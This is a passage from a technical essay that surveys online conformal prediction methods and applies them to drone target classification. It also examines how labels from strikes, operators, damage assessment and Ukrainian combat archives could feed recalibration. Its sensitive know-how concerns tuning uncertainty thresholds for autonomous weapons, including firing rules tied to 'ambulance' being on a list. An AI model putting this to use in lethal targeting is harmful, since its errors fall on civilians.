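4. Shrink each copy's weight according to its penalty, then share a small part of the total weight equally among all eight. Each copy also updates its own level in the usual way.

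If the highest workable level for a tank in the snow is 0.03, a slow copy still at 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.063, and a fast one already at 0.01 gets 0.002. With the recommended settings, this one look lowers the slow copy's weight by about 15% relative to the fast one's. The equal share in step 4 keeps every copy's weight above zero, so the slow one can regain the larger weight when conditions settle.

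The theorem limits regret in every window of a length that the user picks beforehand. Gibbs and Candès used 500 looks, for which the limit is about 0.24 per look in stable conditions. A drone that lists all six labels every time has a regret of only 0.005 per look, so the limit doesn't rule out listing every label. DtACI also loses ACI's exact long-run guarantee unless two of its tuning parameters shrink to zero, which would make it slow to react. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them and found that the coverage error from not doing so was too small to matter in their examples.

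In simulations, DtACI raised its step size soon after the changes in the data became larger and lowered it when they became smaller. AgACI, a similar method that weights old and recent performance equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it. In stable conditions, DtACI did slightly worse than its rivals because its step size can't reach zero.

Weighting copies by past performance is different from running several systems and keeping the shortest list, which can destroy coverage. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, give an example with ten systems. For each look, one system picked at random gives an empty list and the other nine list everything. The shortest list is always empty, so its coverage is zero, even though each system has 90% coverage.

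### Starting afresh at every look

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also limits how long each copy runs. Its method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), starts a new copy, called an expert, at every look. An expert's lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two that divides its look number, so an expert started at look 96 runs 32 times as long as one started at look 97. This keeps the number of active experts small.

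Each expert raises its threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit, in steps that start large and shrink. The drone uses a weighted average of these thresholds, giving more weight to experts that have outperformed this average during their lifetimes. An expert created after the first snowfall starts from the current threshold, but its weight depends only on looks taken in the snow, and its steps are still large.

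SAOCP limits regret in windows of every length at once. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit for k looks out of T is 15√(k(log T + 1)). For 100 looks out of 10,000, the limit is 479, but the total penalty over 100 looks can't exceed about 90 anyway. The theorem therefore shows how the limit grows with window length, but the limit is too loose to guarantee performance in a short phase of a campaign. Guaranteeing coverage in every window requires extra assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

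The experimental results are more encouraging. Bhatnagar and colleagues used 4,227 daily time series from the M4 forecasting competition, each with 120 test steps. The table gives overall coverage for a 90% target and, in brackets, the largest coverage error over any 20 consecutive steps, both averaged over the series. One forecasting model uses boosted decision trees, and the other, Prophet, predicts directly from the date.

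| Method | Boosted trees | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, updated with new scores | 0.769 (0.466) | 0.599 (0.614) |
| Recency weights | 0.818 (0.420) | 0.715 (0.559) |
| Early version of DtACI, adjusting the level | 0.846 (0.308) | 0.767 (0.397) |
| The same, adjusting the threshold directly | 0.875 (0.240) | 0.866 (0.210) |
| One expert with shrinking steps | 0.873 (0.246) | 0.862 (0.220) |
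| SAOCP | 0.869 (0.213) | 0.867 (0.172) |

The user accepts 2 misses in 20 steps. With Prophet, the worst 20-step window contained about 14 misses under split conformal prediction and about 5 under SAOCP. By a rough calculation, even a perfect threshold would have 4 or 5 misses in its worst window through chance alone. All six methods had nearly the same median interval width with Prophet, so the improvement didn't come from wider intervals.

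Bhatnagar and colleagues ran a test closer to the drone's problem, switching between clean and severely corrupted photographs every 500 images. SAOCP and the single expert kept coverage closest to 90% over 100-image windows, especially just after a switch. The early DtACI and recency weights adjusted their list lengths more slowly.

### Raising the threshold before the misses

All these methods wait for misses before they adapt. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, add a forecast. They borrow the design of the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that keeps a quantity such as temperature near a set value, and combine three corrections:

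- The proportional part is the version of ACI that moves the threshold itself by a fixed step, so the threshold rises in a straight line with the number of misses beyond the accepted share.
- The integral part replaces this straight-line relation with a curve that shoots up when the excess misses approach a limit. The list then contains every label, so another miss is impossible.
- The derivative part is a second model, the scorecaster, which predicts how high the next scores will be.

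For the drone, a scorecaster could use the weather forecast to raise the threshold before fog arrives. Long-run coverage holds for any scorecaster whose predictions stay in a suitable range, because the integral part corrects the scorecaster's errors. But the guarantee can tighten very slowly. With the tangent curve from the experiments, the allowed number of excess misses grows like T/log T, so the allowed error in the miss rate shrinks only like 1/log T. After a million looks, the allowed error is still half what it was after 1,000.

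Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a target of 80% coverage. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the intervals from the official combined forecast missed 8 times in 10 weeks, while those from the PID method missed 3 times. The PID method's scorecaster had learned from forecast errors in other states, where the wave came at about the same time. On electricity demand in New South Wales, the scorecaster picked up a daily pattern that the forecasting model had not captured. According to the paper, gains this large require an imperfect forecasting model. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, published in October 2026, combines several PID experts online.

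### Shrinking steps and updated scores

Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate avoid the instability that a fixed step size causes when conditions are stable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that long-run coverage still holds for any sequence.

The adding-up proof for ACI carries over, with the last step size in place of the fixed one. For scores between 0 and B, the miss rate after T looks is within

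(B + η₁) / (η_T T)

of α, where η₁ is the first step and η_T the last. The version in *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) shrinks the steps slightly faster than 1/√t.

If the step starts at 0.1 and shrinks like 1/t^0.6, it is 0.0004 after 10,000 looks. If snow then arrives and the threshold has to rise from 0.85 to 0.95, the rise takes at least 250 misses beyond the accepted share, whereas a fixed step of 0.1 would need only one. Shrinking steps therefore suit a long watch over one area, and a unit that moves to a new theatre should reset them.

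Jun and Ohn (2026) attribute slow adaptation to outdated calibration scores in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*. Most online methods keep each score as it was when the label arrived, even after the model has changed. Jun and Ohn instead recompute every past score with the current model. Because the model has learned from those same examples, its errors on them are too small. For kernel ridge regression, a flexible method for predicting numbers, they correct this by dividing each error by 1 minus the example's influence on its own prediction. An error of 0.3 with an influence of 0.4 becomes 0.5, which is the error of a model fitted without that example.

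ACI then sets the level, so its long-run guarantee still applies. In tests, the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of other online methods. The formula doesn't work for an ordinary neural-network classifier, but a drone team could get a similar benefit by rescoring labelled images held out of training.

### Coverage for each kind of image

For gaps between groups, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, developed a method called MVP, for multivalid prediction. The user names groups of inputs, such as snow, forest and night, which may overlap. MVP then works as follows:

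1. Divide the possible thresholds into ranges, for example 40 of them between 0 and 1.
2. For every group and range, keep a running balance that goes up by 0.1 after a hit and down by 0.9 after a miss. A balance near zero means coverage near 90%.
3. For a look at a snowy forest, combine the balances for snow and for forest in each range.
4. Find two neighbouring ranges, one with too many hits and one with too few, and choose at random between two thresholds very close to the border between them. If every range has too few hits, list everything. If every range has too many, list nothing.

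The method guarantees 90% coverage in each group and within each range of thresholds. The drone with the lens cap on doesn't meet this guarantee, because its full lists have 100% coverage and its empty ones have 0%. The guarantee holds on average over the method's random choices, against any opponent whose scores aren't too concentrated at single values. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) also points out this condition on the scores. The terrain classifier from the rescue-robot study might violate it, because its probabilities are bunched at the extremes. Bastani and colleagues say that adding a little random noise to the scores solves the problem.

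Coverage in a group approaches 90% faster when the drone sees that group more often. MVP's error shrinks almost as fast as the error from chance alone, but the constant in the proof is large. With 20 groups and 40 ranges, the proof guarantees an error below 10 percentage points only after more than ten million looks in a single group and range. Bastani and colleagues believe that the way this constant grows with the number of groups and ranges is due to their proof, not the method.

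Their tests support this. In one, they sorted 5,283 days of prices for the chipmaker AMD into 20 overlapping groups, such as every second day and every third day, and added extra noise to each. ACI's coverage was very close to 90% overall but well below that in most of the groups, in some by 10 to 20 points. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in every group.

In another test, each score was higher than the last, rising from 0 to 0.5. ACI reached its coverage target by giving the widest possible interval most of the time. Its intervals had an average width of 1.84 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.53 for MVP. On 30,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, where a standard method already works well, MVP had 90.2% coverage with an average of 2.14 labels per list, and the standard method had 90.5% coverage with 2.05.

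MVP is weaker at fixing coverage gaps in particular periods, because its balances give old looks as much weight as new ones. In Gibbs and Candès's simulations, it barely adapted to the changes that DtACI tracked. A team could define each month as a group, but the balances would then start empty every month. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives similar guarantees from a fixed archive, but only for exchangeable data.

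A simpler online rule keeps one number for each group and sets the threshold for each look by adding the numbers of the groups that look belongs to. After a miss, each of those numbers rises by 0.9 times the step size, and after a hit, each falls by 0.1 times the step size. The total change in a group's number therefore equals the step size times the group's misses beyond 10% of its looks. If the number grows more slowly than the count of looks in the group, the group's coverage approaches 90%. This is an example of gradient equilibrium, in which the average correction goes to zero.

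Rare groups slow this rule down too. With a step of 0.05 and two groups per look, one for season and one for terrain, the numbers can't grow faster than the square root of the total number of looks. If 10% of looks contain snow, the miss rate in snow is within 61 percentage points of the target after 10,000 looks and within 6 after a million.

### Coverage for each class

These groups can't include "ambulances", because the drone has to assign each image to its groups before the true label is available. It can use the group of images for which the network ranks "ambulance" as the most likely label. But that group leaves out every ambulance that the network classifies as a truck, and those ambulances are the most at risk.

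The drone can instead keep a separate ACI level for each label. It lists "ambulance" if the ambulance score passes a threshold calibrated on ambulances alone, and it updates the ambulance level only when the true label turns out to be "ambulance". The drone's looks at ambulances then form their own ACI sequence, so the usual proof applies to them.

| Step size γ | Most misses possible in 50 ambulances | Ambulances needed to guarantee at most 12% misses | Looks needed, if 5% are ambulances |
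|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25 | 1,045 | 20,900 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 145 | 2,900 |

If only one look in 1,000 showed an ambulance, the larger step would need 145,000 looks for the same guarantee. The level also adjusts to snow only when ambulances are seen in snow, so 1,000 looks in January update it about 50 times.

Capping the ambulance level at 0.1 extends the protection to every phase. In any week with 25 ambulances, γ = 0.05 then allows at most 5 misses, whatever happened in earlier weeks. The cap also makes the lists longer. After three misses in a row, "ambulance" stays on every list until the drone has seen about eight more ambulances, which takes about 160 looks. If a rule forbids firing while "ambulance" is on the list, this delay lowers the risk of hitting an ambulance but also holds up strikes on tanks.

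### Pooling labels across a fleet

A fleet collects labels faster than one drone. If 20 drones make 500 looks each and share one ACI level with γ = 0.005, their looks form a single sequence of 10,000 with at most 1,020 misses, or 10.2%. A drone with its own level may have up to 70 misses in its 500 looks, or 14%.

However, the shared level guarantees coverage only for the fleet as a whole. One drone over marshland could give wrong lists on half of its looks while the other 19 do so on 7.9% of theirs, and the fleet would still meet its 10% target on average. The drones also have to take turns, because each look needs the level as updated after the previous look.

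*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* proposes W-TQA, a method in which units share labels, but each unit's hits and misses adjust only its own level. Each unit sets its threshold from its peers' latest scores, with more weight on peers whose past inputs resemble its own. A drone over marshland, for example, would calibrate mostly on that day's confirmed looks from other drones over marshland.

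One test used 386 American stocks to calibrate predictions for 100 Tokyo stocks over 100 trading days, since the American session ends before Tokyo opens. The table gives average coverage for a 90% target and coverage for the worst-covered tenth of the Tokyo stocks.

| Method | All stocks | Worst-covered tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| Own level only | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Similarity weights only | 0.915 | 0.826 |
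| W-TQA | 0.907 | 0.858 |

The averages are almost identical, so a commander who saw only those would have no reason to prefer one method over another. W-TQA's intervals were on average 6% wider than those from split conformal prediction.

The paper also proves that the data can't be used to check whether the peers resemble the unit. Two drones may fly over the same kind of marsh, but if only the first faces decoys, the second's labels will be misleading for the first. W-TQA also never gives a set that includes every possible answer. Its widest set is limited to answers that score no higher than the highest peer score, so its long-run guarantee holds only if a unit's score seldom exceeds those of all its peers.

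### Guarantees, feedback and tuning

| Method | Guarantee | Feedback | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | Long-run coverage for any sequence | Hit or miss | Step size |
| DtACI | Low regret in windows of one length, long-run coverage only if two parameters shrink to zero | True label | Range of step sizes, window length |
| SAOCP | Low regret in windows of every length, coverage in each only with assumptions about the scores | True label | Highest possible score, lifetimes |
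| PID control | Long-run coverage for any sequence and any bounded scorecaster | Hit or miss, and true labels to train the scorecaster | Step size, integral curve, scorecaster |
| Shrinking steps | Long-run coverage for any sequence, and the right threshold in stable conditions | Hit or miss | How fast the steps shrink |
| Retrospective adjustment | Long-run coverage, for predicted numbers | True value | Model, length of the archive, step size |
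| MVP | Coverage in each named group and threshold range, on average over its random choices | Hit or miss | Groups, number of ranges |
| One level per class | Long-run coverage in each class | True label | Step size for each class |
| One level per fleet | Long-run coverage for the fleet as a whole | Hit or miss from every drone | Step size |
| W-TQA | Long-run coverage for each unit, if its widest sets seldom miss and feedback is random | Peers' true labels, own hit or miss | Similarity scale, step size |

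Some methods need the true label, but a field report may reveal only whether the list contained it. Suppose the list was {tank} and a patrol reports only that the object was not a tank. ACI can count a miss and update as usual. DtACI can't update all its copies, because some would have listed more labels and the report doesn't show whether any of those was right. If each class has its own level, the report isn't enough to determine which level to lower.

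## What labels can a deployed weapon system obtain?

Most online methods need a feedback label after every prediction, either the object's true class or at least whether the prediction set contained it. In the stock and election tests, these labels became available without extra work because markets close every day and counties announce their results. When a drone's prediction set for an object includes "tank", the object's true class may never be known, and even a successful strike doesn't establish it.

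### Strike, damage and identity

After an attack, an army may want to know whether the munition struck the object, how much damage it did, and what the object was. Conformal updating needs only the object's identity. (The words "hit" and "miss" still refer to the list. Munitions strike or go wide.)

Suppose the list is {tank} and the object is a truck with a plywood turret. The munition hits the truck, which burns out and looks like a burning tank on video. The attack succeeded, but the list was wrong because it didn't include "truck". If the object were a real tank, the list would be correct even if the munition missed and landed in a ditch.

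ACI would not work if a team mixed up these facts. Suppose the team counts a list as a miss whenever the munition goes wide, which happens 30% of the time. Then even a list of all six labels counts as a miss on 30% of looks, three times the accepted rate, so the level keeps falling and the drone ends up listing every label every time. If the team instead counts a list as a hit whenever the object is destroyed, each destroyed decoy raises the level and shortens later lists.

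An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how long a mistake about identity can last. The missile destroyed a car that the crew had followed for hours. The military announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack, and took a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried explosives. But the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days later, after *The New York Times* had investigated. The mistake was about the driver, and a vehicle classifier that output "civilian car" would have been correct throughout. Even the Pentagon's correction would therefore not have shown whether a conformal method's lists of possible vehicle types contained the right one.

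Sometimes the damage is uncertain even when the target's identity is known. American aircraft bombed three known Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said within hours that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. But a leaked first assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, recounted in the online law and policy journal Just Security, found the most heavily fortified sites structurally intact. The agency had low confidence in that finding.

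### Four ways a look can end

Most sightings probably lead to no further action. For example, a drone films a truck at the edge of a wood, outputs the prediction set {truck, ambulance} and flies on. Someone may later confirm that it was a truck if a patrol passes or another drone gets a better view, but nobody has much reason to check, and they would have to match their report to one frame among thousands.

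The drone can check its first classification by flying closer. At 300 metres instead of 1,500, the network may recognise the vehicle with near certainty. This gives a label on the same device a few minutes after the first look. The label is still only the network's prediction, and the network would misclassify a good decoy at both distances.

Figures from Ukraine suggest that strikes could provide labels for only a small fraction of looks. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*, the country's defence ministry says its automatic detection system, which runs in the army's DELTA battle-management software, analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, cites the ministry's claim that the system supports the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, or about 60,000 a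 month. If each stream lasts ten minutes and the system classifies one object per second, it takes 60 million looks a month, so one verified label per targeted asset would cover one look in 1,000. Applying each label to every frame of the same object would raise that share, but the frames are nearly identical and would add little information.

Referring a decision to a human gives a much faster label. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a *New York Times* report, notes that most drones with AI still need a person to confirm the target before a strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинская "оборонка" получила 5 млн фото для тренировки ИИ* describes two common ways of using models trained on Ukrainian combat data. Either the operator marks the target and the drone steers itself during the last part of the flight, or the drone flies to an area, identifies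 a target itself and acts on it. In the first case, the operator's judgement reaches the drone within seconds over the existing command link, but in the second there may be no human judgement to send.

ACI needs to know whether the list contained the object's true class, and an operator's answer only partly reveals this. If the list is {tank, infantry fighting vehicle} and the operator approves the strike, the object was probably one of the two, and ACI can count the list as correct. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the object may be an ambulance, a tank next to a school, or a tank that another crew has already destroyed. To get the label, the system would have to ask the operator for the class separately, which takes time when the operator has least to spare.

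The operator also sees the same blurred video as the network. In the Bloomberg figures on Project Maven, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. If that rate held here, the operator's labels would be wrong for 16% of tanks, while the drone's lists are allowed to omit the true class on only 10% of looks.

A reusable drone that stays overhead after dropping a bomb can film the result. Exploding ammunition or a turret thrown clear suggests a real tank, and splintered wood suggests a decoy. The operator may see this within a minute, and analysts can study the full recording once the drone has landed. A technician can then load a new level onto the drone before its next flight. The feedback therefore reaches the device that made the prediction, but only between flights. If the drone takes 500 looks per flight, all 500 use the level loaded before takeoff.

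The strike may also destroy the evidence, since a burnt-out hull can be hard for even an expert to identify. Frames from just before the strike are often better evidence of what the object was, but the classifier used those same frames.

An expendable munition destroys the device that made the prediction. Its camera films the object until impact, perhaps from closer than any other camera will, and the operator keeps a recording if the radio link holds. A second drone may film the result. The label can help other munitions only if a unit on the ground uses it to update the level or calibration set that it loads before each launch. If 20 munitions are in the air at once, they all use the same level, and a label from one does not update the others.

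The munition can't learn much during its own flight either. If it classifies the target ten times a second on a 20-second approach, it classifies the same object 200 times. All 200 classifications share one true label, which arrives after the last of them, if at all.

Jamming makes on-board recognition more valuable, but it also cuts the link that would carry the labels, so even the recording may not get back. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain's defence ministry is inviting companies to propose uses for Ukrainian combat data, especially for technology that works fully when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable.

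Labels are probably easiest to obtain in air defence. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, new Ukrainian interceptor drones already find and destroy Shahed-type attack drones autonomously. Much of the wreckage falls on Ukrainian-controlled territory, so investigators can often establish whether the target was an armed Shahed or one of the cheap decoys that Russia launches alongside them. They usually can't inspect a tank that was hit behind Russian lines.

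### What battle damage assessment records

Armies have a formal process for judging what a strike achieved. In the United States, the rules are in CJCSI 3162, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches its procedures in five days. American doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three parts:

1. Physical damage assessment asks whether the munition struck and what it broke. A first report can draw on cockpit or drone video and may take only hours.
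2. Functional damage assessment asks whether the target can still do its job and how long repairs would take. It draws on more sources, such as satellite images and intercepted messages, and can take days.
3. Target system assessment asks what the damage means for something larger, such as an air-defence network. This can take longer still.

Assessors grade damage as confirmed, probable or possible. These grades measure confidence in the damage, not in the type of target, so a team that used them to discard doubtful labels could still keep wrong target labels. For example, an assessor can be certain that a vehicle burnt out without knowing whether it was a tank.

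None of the three parts is mainly meant to identify the object. Analysts identify a bridge or a power station before the attack, when they choose the target. If a drone found a vehicle only ten minutes ago, its identification may rest on the same video that the classifier used. The assessment can still reveal a mistake, for instance when a satellite image shows pieces of plywood, but it isn't designed to produce a class label for every strike.

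Damage assessment also has limited capacity. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Department of Defense told Congress that damage assessment had been slow and inadequate. The pace and scale of the campaign had overwhelmed the improvised arrangements for it. Drones now provide far more video, but somebody still has to judge it. If an assessor needs 15 minutes per target, assessing 2,000 targets a day takes 500 hours, which would occupy more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Nearly all of that work would go into the 0.1% of looks in the earlier estimate.

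### How wrong assessments can be

NATO's bombing of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999 led to a long dispute about how many vehicles it destroyed. Just after the war, American officials said it had destroyed about 120 tanks. In September 1999, after a team visited the sites and compared the evidence, NATO put the number at 93. A US Air Force report leaked to *Newsweek* in 2000 listed 14 with firm evidence. The Yugoslav army had set out decoys, and NATO officials said it had also removed wrecks, which would explain part of the gap.

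Depending on which count is right, between about a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of the original claims were false. That range isn't an error rate for class labels. A claim could be false because the bomb missed, the tank survived or the target was a wooden decoy, and only the decoy would be a wrong label. If analysts had recorded these three causes separately, a team building a classifier could use the results today.

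Aerial video seems especially poor at showing harm to civilians, because a camera can't see who was inside a building or under the wreckage. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan and found that reviews of air video usually missed deaths that ground investigators later confirmed.

These findings suggest that reviewers' errors aren't random, but because the findings concern casualties, they don't give the share of ambulances that a reviewer would mistake for trucks. Reviewers who expect a military target and see nothing to contradict this will probably confirm the system's proposed label, so the archive will record too few of the system's worst mistakes.

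A closer investigation can correct such errors, but only for a handful of strikes. The Kabul strike was investigated closely because journalists could visit the street and talk to the family. A strike on a truck on a forest track behind the front may never be investigated this way.

### Ukraine's points for strike video

Ukraine seems to come closest to labelling strikes routinely. Under its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units upload video of their strikes. Staff check the video and award points that the units can spend on drones and other equipment. According to press reports in 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one earned 20.

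To award the right number, the staff have to decide whether the munition struck, how much damage it did and what the target was. The scheme should therefore produce all three labels, of which conformal updating needs only the target's identity.

However, units choose which videos to upload and have no reason to submit a strike that earns no points. If a crew realises that its drone destroyed a wooden tank, the video earns nothing, although it would give the classifier one of its most useful labels of the month. Observations that ended without a strike don't appear at all.

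Units also earn more points when reviewers interpret their video generously. A destroyed tank earns more than a damaged one, an old wreck may be counted as a new hit, and two crews may claim the same vehicle. Careful checking should catch many of these claims. But a claim can be rejected for lack of evidence even if the target was a tank, so a team can't treat a rejected claim as a miss.

Even a correct verdict is about the unit's claim, not the classifier's list. To use the verdict as a feedback label, the team would have to store every list with its time and video frame, then find the frame that matches the strike. If the pilot chose the target without help from the classifier, there may be no list to update. The team could still run the network on the recording afterwards, which gives a calibration score but not feedback during the mission.

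### The annotated archives

Ukraine's archives of combat images are much larger than the calibration sets in the examples so far. Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models, holds more than five million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. According to Interfax-Ukraine, most of the frames come directly from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. Livingstone reports that the platform also holds sensor data on millions of object detections.

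The Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, focuses on aerial targets. It contains visual and thermal images from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access. The ministry built the platform with other state bodies and the American software company Palantir.

Ukraine's defence minister announced in March 2026 that the country was opening its battlefield data to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Britain became the first foreign country with access to the Avengers Labs platform, for up to a dozen companies. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that several pilot projects with British companies are under way. Fakti.bg reports that about 30 Ukrainian companies are on the platform, and that foreign companies pay no fee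 but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

Private collections are growing too. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence released a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026). Annotating one frame per minute would mean labeling 30 million frames.

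### Recalibrating from an archive

These archives are well suited to recalibration between missions. Split conformal prediction needs labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. A company could set aside images from some recent flights, run its network on them inside the secure platform, compute the scores and export a single number, the threshold. British companies can't download the images, but they could still recalibrate this way if the platform's rules let them export the threshold.

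The company should set aside whole flights, not single frames. According to Reuters, the defence minister wrote on Telegram that the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights. With five million frames and, say, 50,000 flights, each flight contributes 100 frames on average, many of them probably of the same vehicle. If frames from the same flight are in both the training data and the calibration set, the network will look better than it is. Using one frame from each of 999 set-aside flights would avoid most of this overlap and still give a calibration set large enough for a fairly steady threshold.

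The variety of the images would also help. Fakti.bg mentions tanks in winter, trucks in the dark and thermal images. With these, a team could compute separate thresholds for snow and night, as the method for named families of shifts requires, without waiting for the first misses of the winter.

But the newest images may already be out of date. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. It doesn't publish the length of the delay, and its own forces may get the data sooner. As CEPA describes, Russian crews modify their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, and a model trained on older images may not recognise the result as a tank. Equipment at the front can change within months or sometimes weeks. If the release takes six weeks and a new type of cage spreads in four, the newest available images will mostly show tanks without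 it.

Some classes may be missing altogether. The announcements list military targets but don't mention ambulances or civilian cars. The archive may contain them, since they must appear in many hours of video, but someone would have to annotate them. Without those labels, a team can't set a threshold for ambulances or estimate how often its lists leave them out. If the team calibrated on military vehicles alone, the 90% coverage would apply only to military vehicles.

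An archive of detections also contains little information about the objects that the detector missed. The ministry claims that its system finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. If 90% of the lists for detected targets contain the true label, only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all targets get a list that contains their true label. To calculate the 70% figure, the ministry must have identified the missed targets somehow, perhaps by having people search a sample of videos, but the announcement doesn't explain the method. Those missed targets would make a valuable test set.

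### Gaps in the public record

The announcements give no error rate for the annotations. CEPA quotes Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, as saying that the data are carefully tagged and classified, but a team that aims for 10% misses needs to know whether 1% or 10% of the tags are wrong. A common check is to have two people annotate the same frames independently and count the disagreements, although both could mistake the same decoy for a tank.

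According to Fakti.bg, one company head claims that false signals stayed below 5% during training. This figure describes the company's model, not the annotations. It also excludes targets the model missed, and it may not hold at the front.

The announcements describe data going from the front to the archive and then to developers, who train and test new models. They do not describe feedback to fielded weapons after each look. Developers can also get reports from soldiers through Test in Ukraine, a programme that lets foreign companies try their equipment in conditions close to combat. Neither route would give a drone feedback on whether its last list was right. Ukraine may have a secret system that does, but the public evidence supports only periodic retraining and recalibration.

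A team therefore has several imperfect sources of labels, each covering a different part of what the drone sees. In the table, D marks entries based on published accounts and I marks inferences.

| Label source | Delay | Share of looks labelled | Selection | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look by the same drone | I: seconds to minutes | I: depends on the route | I: objects that stay in view | I: the network can repeat its mistake |
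| Operator's confirmation | D: before the strike, for most drones with AI | I: only looks that reach an operator | I: mostly objects that the system proposes | I: same video as the network, and a refusal can have other reasons |
| Video from a drone overhead | I: minutes, or hours if the link fails | I: some of the looks that lead to a strike | I: places with a second drone or a reusable one | I: good for the strike, weaker for identity |
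| Strike video checked for points | I: hours to days | I: about one look in 1,000 at most | D: strikes that units submit | D: staff check the video. I: units gain from generous readings |
| Formal battle damage assessment | D: hours for the first report, days or longer for later ones | I: about one look in 1,000 at most | D: attacked targets | D: disputed counts in Kosovo, and grades that refer to damage |
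| Wreckage or ground investigation | D: 19 days in Kabul. I: hours to days for drones shot down over friendly territory | I: a tiny fraction | I: places that investigators can reach | I: best evidence of identity, unless someone has moved the wreck |
| Annotated archives | D: delayed release to British companies, length not published | D: over five million frames in Avengers Labs. I: a small fraction of all looks | D: mainly military targets in the published lists | D: no error rate in the announcements |

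## Which methods cope with late, missing or requested labels?

ACI needs the true label after every observation, but a fielded drone's labels mostly arrive late or never. Several newer methods wait for late labels or compensate for missing ones, and one lets the drone request a label instead of giving a list of possible labels.

### Late labels

Suppose the result of every look arrives 50 looks later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* keeps the ACI rule but applies each result to the level for a later look:

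αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where τ is the delay in looks. With τ = 1 this is ordinary ACI. With τ = 5, look 1 sets the level for look 6, look 6 sets it for look 11, and so on, while looks 2, 7 and 12 belong to another chain. A delay of τ looks therefore produces τ copies of ACI that take turns, and no copy learns from the others.

The usual proof applies to each copy. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the number of misses in one copy can differ from 10% of its looks by at most 181, so the miss rate over all copies stays within 181τ/T of 10%. For a delay of 50 looks, this margin is 90.5 percentage points after 10,000 looks, which doesn't rule out a miss on every look. After 100,000 looks the margin is 9 points, which still allows a miss rate of 19%.

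The separate copies do more harm here than the delay. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a single threshold, shared by all looks, that moves whenever a result arrives. Once this threshold is high enough for the drone to list every label, new looks can't be misses, and only results already on their way can add misses. The delay then adds at most τ misses in total, instead of multiplying the margin by τ. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.005, the margin is (200 + 50)/T, or 0.025 after 10,000 looks.

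The same argument applies to ACI's level. If the enemy causes a miss whenever the list leaves out a label, a shared level falls below zero after 23 reported misses. The 23rd report arrives just after look 72, so the enemy causes 72 misses in a row. With 50 separate copies, each copy needs its own 23 misses, so the enemy causes 1,150 in a row. But the shared level overshoots, because the remaining 49 reports push it down to −0.22, and the drone then lists all six labels for about 500 looks.

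A shared threshold also copes with uneven delays, as long as every label arrives within a known maximum delay. It suits a drone that takes 500 looks per flight and gets all its labels after landing. The margin is (200 + 500)/T, which is 7 percentage points after 20 flights, but every list on the first flight could be wrong.

### Old labels and changed conditions

A late label may describe conditions that no longer exist. The delayed-feedback paper measures this risk by dividing the delay by the process's memory, where memory is the number of steps it takes for correlation with the past to fall to about 37% of its initial value.

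Suppose the drone passes through foggy and clear stretches that each last 20 looks on average. The memory is then 9.5 looks, and a delay of 50 looks gives a ratio of about 5, so by the time a label arrives, it is almost useless for judging whether the drone is in fog. If conditions instead alternate between snow and no snow, and each phase lasts 5,600 looks, the memory is about 2,800 looks and the ratio is 0.02. The same delay hardly matters in this case, except just after a switch.

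The paper also extends Gibbs and Candès's bound on the chance of a miss at a given moment. The bound now depends on how far the ideal level moves during the delay, rather than between consecutive looks. In the snow example, the best step size rises from 0.005 to 0.035, and the bound on the typical gap between the actual chance of a miss and 10% rises from 10 to 27 percentage points.

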